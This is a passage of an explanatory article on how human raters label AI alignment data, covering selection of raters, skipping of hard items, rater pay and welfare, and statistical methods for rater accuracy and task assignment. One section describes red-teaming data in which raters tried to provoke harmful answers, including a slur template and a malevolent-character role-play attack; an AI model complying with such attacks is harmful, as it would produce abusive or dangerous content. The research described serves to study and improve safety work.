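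These tests were better suited to sensitive items than to technically hard ones. For the hard ones, OpenAI relied on raters to skip anything outside their expertise, much as GlobalLogic later did. But some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak, rather than skip them.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors who had taken no test. The screened group may still have been better at recognising harm, since raters can agree and be wrong. But most comparisons in the training data have only one label because of cost, so a mistake on a hard item had little chance of being caught by a second rater.

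Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates negative sorting. The raters worked full-time and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Raters could also skip items, which could still have moved hard items towards overconfident raters, but the researchers don't report who skipped which items.

Anthropic invited US raters with Masters status on Mechanical Turk to talk to its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, because they expected them to have better judgement too.

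The results did not clearly support that theory. Raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average, where chance agreement would be 50%. The average rater would probably have fallen below OpenAI's 75% cutoff, though the two companies measured agreement on different items.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with ability. Raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which anyone could have caught by clicking on them. The researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking. Mechanical Turk also paid by the task, so a rater who stopped to check links would have earned less per hour. A more expert rater working on the same terms might also have skipped the check.

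When so few people supply most of the labels, one person's misunderstanding can affect a lot of data. If 20 raters produced 80% of Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 pairs, each labelled about 6,400 pairs on average. This concentration is a selection effect, but it isn't evidence of negative sorting, because the same people may have labelled both the easy and the hard items.

### When raters write the hard items themselves

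The work was almost as concentrated among a few raters in Anthropic's red-teaming project, where raters tried to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks from 324 raters in the United States. About 50 raters made about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, while the others averaged 28.

Ganguli and colleagues had raters talk to a model and choose the more harmful of its two replies at each turn. They assigned raters to models at random so that the better attackers wouldn't all test the same model. But the raters chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance.

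Here, if no rater thought of a subject or wanted to attempt it, the data contained no items on it. On a normal labelling project, a hard item that one rater refuses still exists, and it goes to somebody else or stays unlabelled. The researchers found no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned partly from Python code. The data also lacked a kind of attack that Anthropic's own staff discovered, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character.

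Some raters saved effort by repeating one template, which asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, and changing only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to Mechanical Turk's incentives, since raters there earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could earn more by finishing faster.

Other raters chose topics that may have been too hard for them to judge. They asked for instructions on building a bomb or making methamphetamine, then had to decide which reply was more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure these raters knew enough about weapons or chemistry to do this. A reply that names the wrong chemical may look just as dangerous as one that would work. The researchers suggested letting raters flag attacks that need expertise to evaluate, similar to the note GlobalLogic's raters later had to add.

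### Who reads the harmful material

People who write their own attacks have some control over what they read. Ganguli and colleagues worried more about a follow-up task, in which three reviewers read and rated each of 1,000 conversations that other people had written. They limited this work to Upwork raters, with whom they had a closer relationship, and paid at least $20 an hour. Reviewers could preview and skip conversations, and could talk to the researchers and each other on Slack.

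The reviewers seemed to cope well. In 49 survey responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they had agreed to do the work and could skip anything they disliked, so the survey can't show how a random group of raters would have felt.

Even under good conditions, the reviewers didn't agree much on whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement reached at most 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Skipping may also have made the labels more lenient, if the people most disturbed by a subject avoided it. The published data don't list skips, so nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

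Consent seems to have mattered less at GlobalLogic. Fraizer describes Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor on a project that trains Google's AI to filter hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Sawyer received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm mental health and decided not to sign it. GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter, and the working conditions stayed the same. Futurism, citing a 2025 Guardian report, adds that Sawyer was contracted as a generalist rater and was shocked to be given distressing content.

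Google's rule about skipping, by contrast, required consent forms for rating some harmful prompts. The waiver may have been a different document, and Sawyer is only one person, but Sawyer's account suggests that a manager can assign harmful material to a rater who didn't volunteer for it.

The hourly pay in these accounts varies widely.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Kenyan contractors identifying violent and abusive content for OpenAI | Under $2 |
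| Raters of Google's Bard, 2023 | From $14 |
| Anthropic's red-teamers on Mechanical Turk | At least $15 to $19 |
| GlobalLogic's generalist raters, 2025 | From $16 |
| GlobalLogic's super raters, 2025 | $20 or more |
| Anthropic's reviewers of harmful conversations | At least $20 |

The first figure comes from a 2023 Time magazine investigation that Fraizer cites. The figure for Anthropic's red-teamers is based on an assumed two sets of conversations an hour, a pace the researchers found raters could manage. Some of the worst-paid and some of the best-paid raters in the table handled disturbing material. GlobalLogic subcontractors such as Sawyer took home about two-thirds of what their colleagues earned, after staffing agencies took a cut.

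Low pay doesn't mean low accuracy, though. A Kenyan contractor earning $2 an hour may have had few alternatives and been very good at the job. These cases show that some harmful work went to people with little bargaining power, but not that those people were less careful, so the cases aren't evidence of negative sorting by skill.

Some working conditions could reduce accuracy no matter who the raters are. GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate, according to Fraizer, but in early 2025 it stopped them from asking each other too many questions. On a borderline item, a colleague's opinion may be the only help a rater can get. Both OpenAI and Anthropic set up channels where raters could ask for help.

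### Records of who labelled what

To test for negative sorting, a researcher would need to know who labelled each item, how hard the item was and how good the rater was. Knowing who else had been offered the item would also help. Developers have published some of this information in at least three datasets.

For every attack, Ganguli and colleagues recorded an anonymous number for the red-teamer, the platform the red-teamer came from, and the red-teamer's own rating of how well the attack worked. OpenAI's documentation for an earlier set of comparisons, in which raters chose between summaries, shows an identifier for the rater behind each choice. Some of these records also include how confident the rater was.

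The most useful of the three is OpenAI's PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to maths problems. According to SourceForge, each record includes the rater's identifier, the time and whether the item was a quality check. It also records why the rater finished, such as finding an error, reaching the solution, deciding the problem was bad or giving up.

OpenAI gave every rater the same quality-control solutions and compared their answers with gold labels. This measures raters' skill independently of which other items they were given, and Microsoft's data had no such measure. A researcher could use OpenAI's measure to check whether less accurate raters labelled the harder problems, or whether more accurate raters gave up on the harder problems more often.

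None of these datasets lists every rater who was offered an item. PRM800K may include a rater who gave up on a maths problem, but it has no record of one who saw the problem and closed the page, or of a capable rater who was never offered it. The published records can therefore show who labelled the hard items, but not all the choices that led to those raters labelling them.

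## Can the sorting be detected and corrected from the labels?

A developer that records who labelled each item could check whether its weaker raters labelled the harder ones. But developers usually use labelling errors to identify both weak raters and hard items. If a rater makes many mistakes, sorting makes it difficult to tell whether the rater is weak or the items were hard. Statistical methods can sometimes separate the two explanations. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on other kinds of labelling, and the little work on alignment data mostly shows which records are missing.

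### How the better rater gets the lower score

Suppose two raters label 100 items each, and the client somehow knows every correct answer.

| | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Items labelled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled rater | 98% | 80% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 83.6% |
| Weaker rater | 95% | 55% | 90 easy, 10 hard | 91.0% |

The skilled rater is better on both kinds of item but scores lower overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If each had labelled 50 easy and 50 hard items, the skilled rater would have scored 89% and the weaker one 75%.

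A client who drops every rater below 85% accuracy would lose the skilled rater and keep the weaker one. The skilled rater could avoid this by switching to the weaker rater's mix of items, which would raise the skilled rater's accuracy to 96.2%. So ranking raters by raw accuracy also rewards them for avoiding hard items.

Sorting also distorts estimates of difficulty. The same hard items have an error rate of 20% if only skilled raters label them and 45% if only weaker raters do. Hard items therefore look easier than they are under positive sorting and harder under negative sorting.

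The client could compare raters fairly by giving everyone the same gold items, as long as some of the items are hard. On easy items, these two raters would score 98% and 95%, which gives little indication of the 25-point gap between them on hard ones. Approval rates have a similar weakness. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022) warn in *Trustworthy Human Computation* that a rater's past approval rate may be a poor guide to how they will do on a different kind of task.

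### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most alignment items have no known answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records, where several observers record an answer and nobody knows the true one. Their method, now called the Dawid–Skene model, estimates the raters' error rates and the true answers together. A common version works like this:

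1. Treat the majority answer on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, so that accurate raters count for more. Then repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The second step produces a table of error rates for each rater, called a confusion matrix. It can show, for example, that a rater labels 30% of harmful chatbot answers as safe but only 2% of safe ones as harmful.

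Suppose an item has two possible answers, equally likely in advance, and each rater makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The vote of a rater with accuracy *p* then has a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the model has correctly estimated the overall accuracies in the table, the skilled rater's vote has a weight of 1.63 and the weaker rater's 2.31. When they disagree on a hard item, the model chooses the weaker rater's answer and gives it a 66% chance of being right. The real chance is 23%, because the weights on hard items should be 1.39 for the skilled rater and 0.20 for the weaker one.

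The model goes wrong here because it gives each rater the same error rates on every item. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the model's key assumption as the independence of raters' responses once the correct answer is known. Variation in difficulty breaks this assumption. If one good rater gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, and the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too.

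Some researchers now use the method on alignment data, to rate the people who compare chatbot answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) argues that because the method estimates reliability scores and true preferences together, the scores take difficulty into account and don't unfairly penalize people who labelled many ambiguous comparisons. That doesn't follow, because even if the method worked out every true preference correctly, the skilled rater in the example would still score 83.6% and the weaker one 91%.

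### Adding difficulty to the model

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, tried to fix this with GLAD, a model that also estimates how difficult each item is. It gives the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β measures how easy the item is. An α of zero means the rater is guessing, and a negative α means the rater is usually wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions. As an item gets harder, β falls towards zero and everyone's accuracy moves towards 50%.

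In one simulation, 50 raters labelled the same 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%.

| Method | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 8.4% |
| GLAD | 4.5% |

Whitehill and colleagues report 25 good raters for every bad one, but they probably meant the reverse. With so many good raters, majority voting would make almost no mistakes, but its error rate was 11.2%, which roughly fits a crowd with two good raters in 50. The easy images raise the bad raters' overall accuracy to 77%, so Dawid–Skene would give a good rater only about three times the weight of a bad one, when the right ratio on hard images is about 18.

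GLAD also did better than majority voting at telling smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, a real task that is difficult even for specialists. Raters on Mechanical Turk supplied 3,572 labels for 160 photographs. GLAD's answers matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting.

Both tests were run under conditions that favoured GLAD. In the simulation, every rater labelled every image, so there was no sorting. In the other test, the photographs had about 22 labels each.

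The formula can also fit badly. If GLAD matched the skilled rater's 98% and 80%, and the weaker rater's 95% on easy items, it would predict 74% for the weaker rater on hard items instead of 55%. The older Rasch model, from research on exams, subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This predicts 61%, which is much closer. It also allows ordinary raters to do worse than chance on a very hard item, as they might when the flawed proof is more persuasive. In GLAD, only raters with negative ability can do worse than chance, and they would do even worse on easy items.

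*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model and several extensions to six crowdsourced datasets, with and without expert-confirmed answers. The two sets of ability estimates agreed closely on five datasets, but the difficulty estimates were less reliable. Models of this family recovered the correct labels best on four datasets, though only by small margins.

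These results suggest that a client can often estimate raters' ability without an answer key. They are weaker evidence that the models can correct for sorting, because both fits used the same record of who labelled what. If sorting distorted the ability estimates, it could have distorted both sets in the same way.

### Why raters need items in common

All these methods learn about raters by comparing their answers on the same items. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and their errors are independent. On two-answer items, two raters with accuracies *p* and *q* agree with probability:

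*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The three pairs therefore agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. A client who sees only those three numbers can calculate the three accuracies, provided the raters do better than chance. But if the first and third raters never label the same item, one of the numbers is missing and the client can't calculate the accuracies.

If one group of raters labels only hard items and another labels only easy ones, the client can't tell from the labels whether the first group consists of strong raters with hard items or weak raters with easy ones. In the Rasch model, adding one point to the ability of everyone in the first group and to the difficulty of all their items leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In GLAD, doubling the group's abilities and halving the β values of its items has the same result.

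The software will still produce an answer, because it starts with assumptions about abilities and difficulties. Whitehill and colleagues assume that all raters' abilities come from one bell curve and all items' difficulties from another. Where the labels can't separate skill from difficulty, the estimates depend on the assumption that the two groups are alike, which sorting makes false.

If only weak raters saw the hard items, the labels might not reveal a problem. Suppose three raters are each right 40% of the time on a set of misleading items. Each pair agrees 52% of the time, which is also how often raters with 60% accuracy would agree. A model that assumes raters do better than chance will estimate their accuracy at 60% and accept the wrong answers. If the raters are right 55% of the time, each pair agrees on 50.5% of items, which is low enough for the client to see that something is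 wrong. But the client can't tell from low agreement which answers are correct, or whether a better rater would have found the items easy.

*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) proposes a repair for clients who can assign raters. Suppose Ann and Ben have no items in common. The client brings in two more raters, Cara and Dan. Cara labels some of Ann's items, Dan labels some of Ben's, and Cara and Dan both label some of the same items. By comparing Ann with Cara, Cara with Dan, and Dan with Ben, the client can calculate how often Ann and Ben would have agreed.

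For hard alignment items, the additional raters would need to be capable people who label both easy and hard items. But the calculation assumes, as Dawid–Skene does, that each rater's error rates stay the same across items. Ibrahim and Fu note that it is unclear whether clients can reliably recover the true values in models that include difficulty.

Outside researchers usually can't test alignment datasets for sorting, though a developer with its own records might be able to. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT training data had a single label, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, say that often no more than one person scores each pair of answers. With one label per item, agreement between raters can't be measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, say that the available datasets also don't reliably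 identify raters and often lack detailed records of how tasks reached them.

### What exam researchers learned about choice

Exam researchers face a similar problem when students choose which questions to answer. A student who scores 70% on hard questions may know more than one who scores 80% on easy ones.

*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) gives two conditions under which the standard Rasch model still works. First, students can't tell which questions they would get right. Second, strong and weak students choose equally hard questions. Positive or negative sorting breaks the second condition by definition. *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) had already concluded that the usual models don't solve the problem.

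Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, had students choose between questions and then answer all of them, which showed how they would have done on the questions they turned down. In Pena and colleagues' account, 225 students took part, and one pair contained a question much harder than the other. Only 20% of students chose the hard question. Those students would have done far better on the easy one, and the students who chose the easy one did better than they did on both.

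This is negative sorting, and it happened without any difference in pay. Pena and colleagues suggest that stronger students are better at seeing which question is harder. Skilled raters may have the same advantage when they decide what to skip. But unlike a student, who loses marks for choosing badly, a rater may lose nothing if the client can't check the answer.

Thissen and colleagues concluded that "allowing choice while having fair tests is only possible when it is unnecessary". To adjust fairly for students' choices, examiners have to know how the students would have done on the questions they didn't choose, and letting students choose makes that hard to find out.

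Detecting that people aren't choosing at random is easier. Pena and colleagues count how many students chose both questions in each possible pair, then compare the counts with what random choice would produce. If many pairs are unusually popular, the choices probably weren't random. A client could run the same check on raters without knowing any correct answers. But a queue that hands out items in batches would also produce popular pairs, so the client would have to allow for that. An unusual pattern also doesn't show whether strong or weak raters took the hard items.

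### Weighting votes by how likely they were

Another approach is to correct the vote for which raters did the labeling. One of the datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used, in which 44 people identified the genre of music clips, suggests why this might be needed. The majority vote was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the average rater, although voting normally improves on individuals. The average counts every rater equally, but raters who label more clips have more influence on the vote. The busiest raters may therefore have been less accurate, though tied votes among the ten genres could also explain some of the difference.

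Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tried to correct for such patterns with inverse propensity weighting. In an ordinary vote, each label counts once. In the weighted vote, it counts as:

1 / probability that this rater would label this item

Suppose two raters each had an 80% chance of labelling an item and a third had a 10% chance. If each vote is weighted by the inverse of that chance, the first two count 1.25 each and the third counts 10, so the third rater outvotes the other two. On average, the weighted totals match what the client would get if every rater labelled every item.

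The client has to estimate these probabilities. Ueda and colleagues make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and mark which items each rater labelled. They then fit a simple pattern to the marks, such as some people labelling more than others, and read the probabilities from it. One setting controls how closely the pattern follows the table. If the fit is too loose, every probability is near 50%, and if it is too tight, every existing label gets a probability near 100%. All the votes count about equally in both cases, so the method makes a difference only at settings between these extremes.

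Ueda and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They first measured the correlation between how many answers each rater gave and how accurate the rater was. They then kept only some of the labels. The accuracies below are for two labels per item.

| Task | Correlation | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.384 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Which event came first? | −0.377 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
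| Which meaning does a word have? | 0.062 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 0.097 | 0.882 | 0.880 |

Weighting helped most where the busiest raters were the least accurate. In the first two datasets, some busy raters were right only about half the time on two-answer questions, so they were probably guessing. When an item has two votes and two possible answers, weighting changes the result only if the raters disagree, and it then selects the answer from the rater who was less likely to label the item. The gain of about four points therefore comes entirely from breaking ties against busy raters.

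With more labels, it was more useful to estimate each rater's accuracy. These are the results for the first dataset.

| Method | 2 labels | 5 labels | 8 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 0.769 | 0.845 | 0.896 |
| Weighted vote | 0.809 | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.757 | 0.899 | 0.925 |
| GLAD | 0.788 | 0.894 | 0.921 |

With two labels per item, Dawid–Skene did worse than simply counting votes, probably because raters had too few items in common.

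Weighting can also make labels less accurate. In simulations with 20 raters and 100 items, Ueda and colleagues found that weighting improved accuracy when the people most likely to answer were less accurate, but that the ordinary vote was better when likelihood of answering and accuracy were uncorrelated or positively correlated. A client needs true labels to find out which case applies, so it usually can't know in advance whether weighting will help.

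These tests provide little evidence about hard items in particular. Ueda and colleagues measured how much each rater answered but not how hard the items were. Both raters in the opening example labelled 100 items, so a correlation between volume and accuracy could not detect the sorting between them.

If the estimated probabilities did capture who takes which items, the result could be worse. Suppose the two raters chose from a pool of 100 easy and 100 hard items, and the skilled rater had an 80% chance of labelling each hard item while the weaker one had a 10% chance. Inverse propensity weighting would then count the weaker rater's vote eight times as much on hard items. The weaker rater would win every disagreement on those items, although the skilled one is right 77% of the time. The weighting is meant to recreate random assignment, which here would produce worse labels than letting the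 raters choose.

Under negative sorting, the weights would favour the few skilled raters who labelled hard items, which requires that some skilled raters did label them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue more generally that every kind of rater must have some chance of seeing every kind of text. Their example is people who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics and may also prefer answers full of technical detail. If nobody else asks about those topics, you can't tell from the data whether the topic or the expertise explains the preference. Assigning prompts at random would separate the two.

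### A cancer study that had to correct for choice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers need for a correction to work. The study compared examinations that German radiologists read with and without AI support, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each examination. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each examination.

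The AI marked examinations it classified as clearly normal, and radiologists could see this mark before choosing which software to use. Some read all the "normal" examinations with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI software initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when colleagues had used the same program. This put a disproportionate share of the easier examinations in the AI group, where 59.4% had the normal mark, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

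The researchers hadn't expected this. They learned about it from feedback sessions with the radiologists and the software company, and changed their analysis plan because the original one could have been severely biased. They estimated the probability that radiologists would use the AI for each examination, based on who read the examination and whether it had the normal mark. They then used overlap weighting, which gives most weight to examinations where radiologists were about as likely to use the AI as not.

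Inverse propensity weighting can become unstable in this situation. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 98% of normal examinations, each one they read without it would count 50 times. Overlap weighting avoids such extremes, but its result mainly describes radiologists who used both kinds of software.

Before weighting, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, a gap of about 8%. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gap of 17.6%, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. The raw figures understated the apparent benefit of AI because the AI group had fewer suspicious examinations.

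Eisemann and colleagues had unusually good data. The AI had assessed every examination, including those that radiologists read without it, so both groups had the same measure of suspicion. The researchers knew who had read each examination, most radiologists had contributed to both groups, and further medical tests confirmed the cancers. The correction still assumes that no important unrecorded reason influenced whether radiologists used the AI. The software company also took part in the research.

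An alignment developer could copy some of this by having a model estimate each item's difficulty before raters see it and recording which items each rater accepts or skips. But the developer would still need an equivalent of the medical tests.

### Checking a random sample

The most practical test is to assign a sample of items to raters at random and have experts establish the correct labels. The developer first divides the items into easy, medium and hard, using a measure that doesn't depend on who labeled them, such as a model's uncertainty or the item's subject and length. It then draws enough items from each group, because a simple random sample might contain very few hard ones. Rare items that matter for safety can have their own group.

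The sampled items should look like ordinary work and pay the same, so that raters don't take special care. Raters should have to label them, or the developer should at least record every skip, since otherwise selection will affect the sample again. The experts should decide on the correct label without seeing the raters' answers. If they can't agree, the item may have no correct label, and the developer should report it separately instead of counting any rater as wrong.

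Because every rater gets a similar mix of items, their scores at each difficulty level can be compared directly. With 100 hard items each, the two raters in the example would score around 80% and 55%, with margins of error of about 8 and 10 points, small enough to tell the raters apart. With 20 hard items each, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 28 points, which is larger than the 25-point difference.

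The developer can then combine these scores with its records of who labels the hard items in ordinary work. Suppose half the raters are like the skilled one and half are like the weaker one. Random assignment would give 67.5% accuracy on hard items. If the weaker raters supply 69% of those labels, as in the earlier example of a skip button, the sorting is negative and accuracy falls to about 63%, nearly five points lower than under random assignment.

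Without usable records, the developer could compare ordinary labels with labels from randomly assigned raters on the same hard items. This takes far more checking, with roughly 750 labels needed from each process just to bring the margin of error down to the size of that five-point gap.

The sample also makes the statistical methods more useful. It shows whether the sorting is positive or negative, and so whether weighting is likely to help. It gives raters items in common, which the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD both need. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing an item's label at the correct answer when that answer is known, which helps GLAD estimate the raters' abilities and the difficulty of other items.

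A random sample can cover only the people who work on the project. If the pay was too low for the best specialists to join, the audit might find no sorting among the raters who did, even though none of them labels the hard items well. Comparing their labels with the experts' answers would still reveal the problem, because every rater would score badly on those items.

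## Which assignment methods send hard items to capable raters?

If an audit shows that weak raters are labelling the hard items, the developer can have software assign items instead of letting raters choose them. The software needs to estimate which items are hard and which raters can handle them, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate. The best test with real people used medical abstracts. The evidence for alignment data is weaker, because experiments on choosing between raters used simulated ones, and research with real preference labels has mostly studied whether a person or a model should label an item, not which person.

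### Taking the choice away

Random assignment needs no information about raters or items. It removes sorting, but it wastes skilled raters' ability on easy items. In the earlier example, the skilled rater gets 98% of easy items and 80% of hard ones right, and the weaker rater gets 95% and 55%. If they share 100 easy and 100 hard items equally at random, they make about 36 mistakes between them. If the skilled rater takes all the hard items and the weaker rater takes all the easy ones, they make 25. The easy labels get slightly worse and the hard ones much better.

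Random assignment also works only if raters label what they receive. If they can skip items or quit when the work gets difficult, they are again choosing which items they label.

Law, Terzic and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions*, compared manual and automatic assignment of 232,022 CT examinations at a New York cancer centre over two one-year periods. In the first year, radiologists picked examinations from shared lists according to their availability and expertise. In the second year, software ranked the unreported examinations by the patient's next appointment, then by age, and gave them to whoever was available.

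Urgent requests for a report, which interrupt radiologists, fell from 25 to 10 a day. The average time to a report fell from 914 to 474 minutes for patients without an immediate appointment, and from 337 to 251 minutes for those with a same-day appointment.

Law and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Fewer interruptions might mean fewer mistakes, but the ranking rule ignores difficulty, so we can't tell from the study whether hard scans reached better readers. Other changes may explain some of the improvement, since the study had no comparison hospital and the second year began during the pandemic. At one clinic, waiting times fell by 9 minutes even for patients who didn't have a scan that day, compared with 12 minutes for those who did.

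### Learning who is good as raters arrive

Software can use skill better if it measures each rater first. *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (2013), by Chien-Ju Ho, Shahin Jabbari and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, proposes a method for doing this when raters arrive one at a time:

1. Give the rater gold items of each kind, and estimate their accuracy on each.
2. Use the earliest raters to find out which kinds of item few people label well, and give those kinds a higher weight.
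3. Give each later rater the items where their accuracy is most useful, taking the weights into account.

The method values a label from a rater with accuracy *p* at:

(2*p* − 1)²

A label from a rater who guesses at random therefore has a value of zero. On easy items, a label from the skilled rater in the example has a value of 0.92, and one from the weaker rater 0.81. On hard items, the values are 0.36 and 0.01. An item needs labels with a total value of 4.6 to guarantee an error rate below 10%. For a hard item, that takes 13 raters like the skilled one or 461 like the weaker one. The target is cautious and fewer labels would often be enough, but the difference explains why the method reserves skilled raters for hard items.

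The method is also guaranteed to use close to the minimum number of labels that a planner who knew every rater's accuracy from the start would need, provided that enough raters arrive and their order is random. The paper reports more accurate labels at lower cost when the available raters are diverse.

The main weakness is the amount of testing. A client with ten kinds of item who wants 20 gold answers on each must pay every rater to label 200 items whose answers it already has. Some of those items are hard, and their gold answers are expensive to establish. Abraham and colleagues, whose Microsoft data showed how much raters differ on hard items, point out that the amount of testing doesn't depend on the answers collected so far, so a rater who fails the first ten items still takes the rest. Hettiachchi and colleagues add that methods requiring a lot of time and effort to implement don't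 suit one-off jobs.

Abraham and colleagues tried a cheaper approach, in which raters take no separate test. Each rater has a score:

share of past answers that matched the final label + 1 / √(number of past answers)

The next item goes to the rater with the highest score. A rater with 360 matches out of 400 scores 0.95. A newer rater with four out of four scores 1.5, so the system keeps assigning items to the newer rater until it has more data on that rater. In a simulation with 1,000 raters, this method used 35% to 50% fewer labels than random assignment at the same error rate.

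In that simulation, though, every item was equally hard for a given rater. With real items, a rater who received mostly hard ones would look weak. The final label also comes from a majority vote among the raters the system chose. Abraham and colleagues warn of "self-fulfilling loops", in which trusted raters share a mistake, the system records it as the correct answer, and their scores go up.

### Asking more people when raters disagree

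Another way to avoid testing is to start every item with ordinary raters and ask more people only if they disagree. Abraham and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. After *t* votes on a two-answer item, the system stops if the leading answer is ahead by at least:

*C*√*t* − ε*t*

A larger *C* buys more votes and fewer errors. A larger ε makes the system give up sooner on close contests, and values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. Suppose *C* is 1.5 and ε is 0.2. If the first two raters agree, the system stops. If they split, it stops at the fifth vote only if the next three raters all agree. It will always stop by the 47th vote, however close the contest. (The published version also rounds the threshold up or down at random.)

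On 800 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, using all ten available labels per item gave an error rate of about 11%. The stopping rule had roughly the same error rate with an average of about six labels per item.

This method sends hard items to more raters, but not to better ones, so Abraham and colleagues tested a version that weights raters by quality scores from their past work. All raters start with equal weight. With each further vote on an item, a good rater's weight rises by, say, 10% and a bad rater's falls by 10%, so by the tenth vote a good rater counts about six times as much as a bad one. In simulations based on the Microsoft error rates, weighting helped. But a flexible number of votes without weights still beat a fixed number with weights, so most of the benefit may come from stopping early on easy items.

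The rule works only if the most common answer is the right one. When raters agree on a wrong answer, the system stops and records the item as easy. Suppose weak raters each get a hard item wrong 60% of the time. Two of them will agree 52% of the time, and 69% of those agreements will be wrong.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used a simple form of escalation on alignment data, asking for more labels when an item had no clear majority. Their items concern AI agents that act for a user, for example by sending an email, and may reveal something private. Raters on Prolific read two possible actions, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and chose the better one. Each rater received six random items from those remaining. Training items got at least two labels and test items at least three.

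The escalation was modest, with training items averaging 2.47 labels and none receiving more than six. The extra raters came from the same pool as the first ones. The 599 raters supplied 3,516 labels, an average of just under six each, so the researchers had little evidence about who was good at the work.

More votes also couldn't supply information that raters lacked. Raters saw the two actions but not the emails, documents and memories the agent had worked from, so they had trouble noticing what both actions left out. The researchers compared the majority labels on 60 actions with their own careful labels. Agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.62 for leaks but 0.39 for omissions. The researchers don't report how much the additional labels improved either figure.

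Some of the hardest items probably never reached a person. Raters saw a pair only if all three AI models judged that at least one action leaked and most of them agreed on which action was better. Disagreement among raters, by contrast, brought in more people.

### Predicting which items are hard

A developer could send hard items straight to experts if it could recognise them beforehand. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) tested this on abstracts of medical trials. Raters on Mechanical Turk had marked the words describing the patients, treatments and outcomes in 4,741 abstracts.

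The researchers measured a sentence's difficulty by how badly the ordinary raters' marks matched the correct ones. Medical experts had supplied the correct marks for 191 test abstracts. For the rest, the researchers substituted the predictions of a tagging model trained on the ordinary raters' marks. They then trained a second model to predict difficulty from the sentence alone. Its predictions correlated with the measured difficulty at 0.55 to 0.62, which is far from perfect but good enough to rank abstracts.

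Difficulty was only weakly related to disagreement between raters, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. In many sentences, the tagging model marked a phrase that no ordinary rater had marked. Some of these marks were mistakes, but others were in hard sentences full of jargon. The raters agreed on those sentences because none of them recognised the phrase, so a system that escalated items only when raters disagreed would have accepted their labels.

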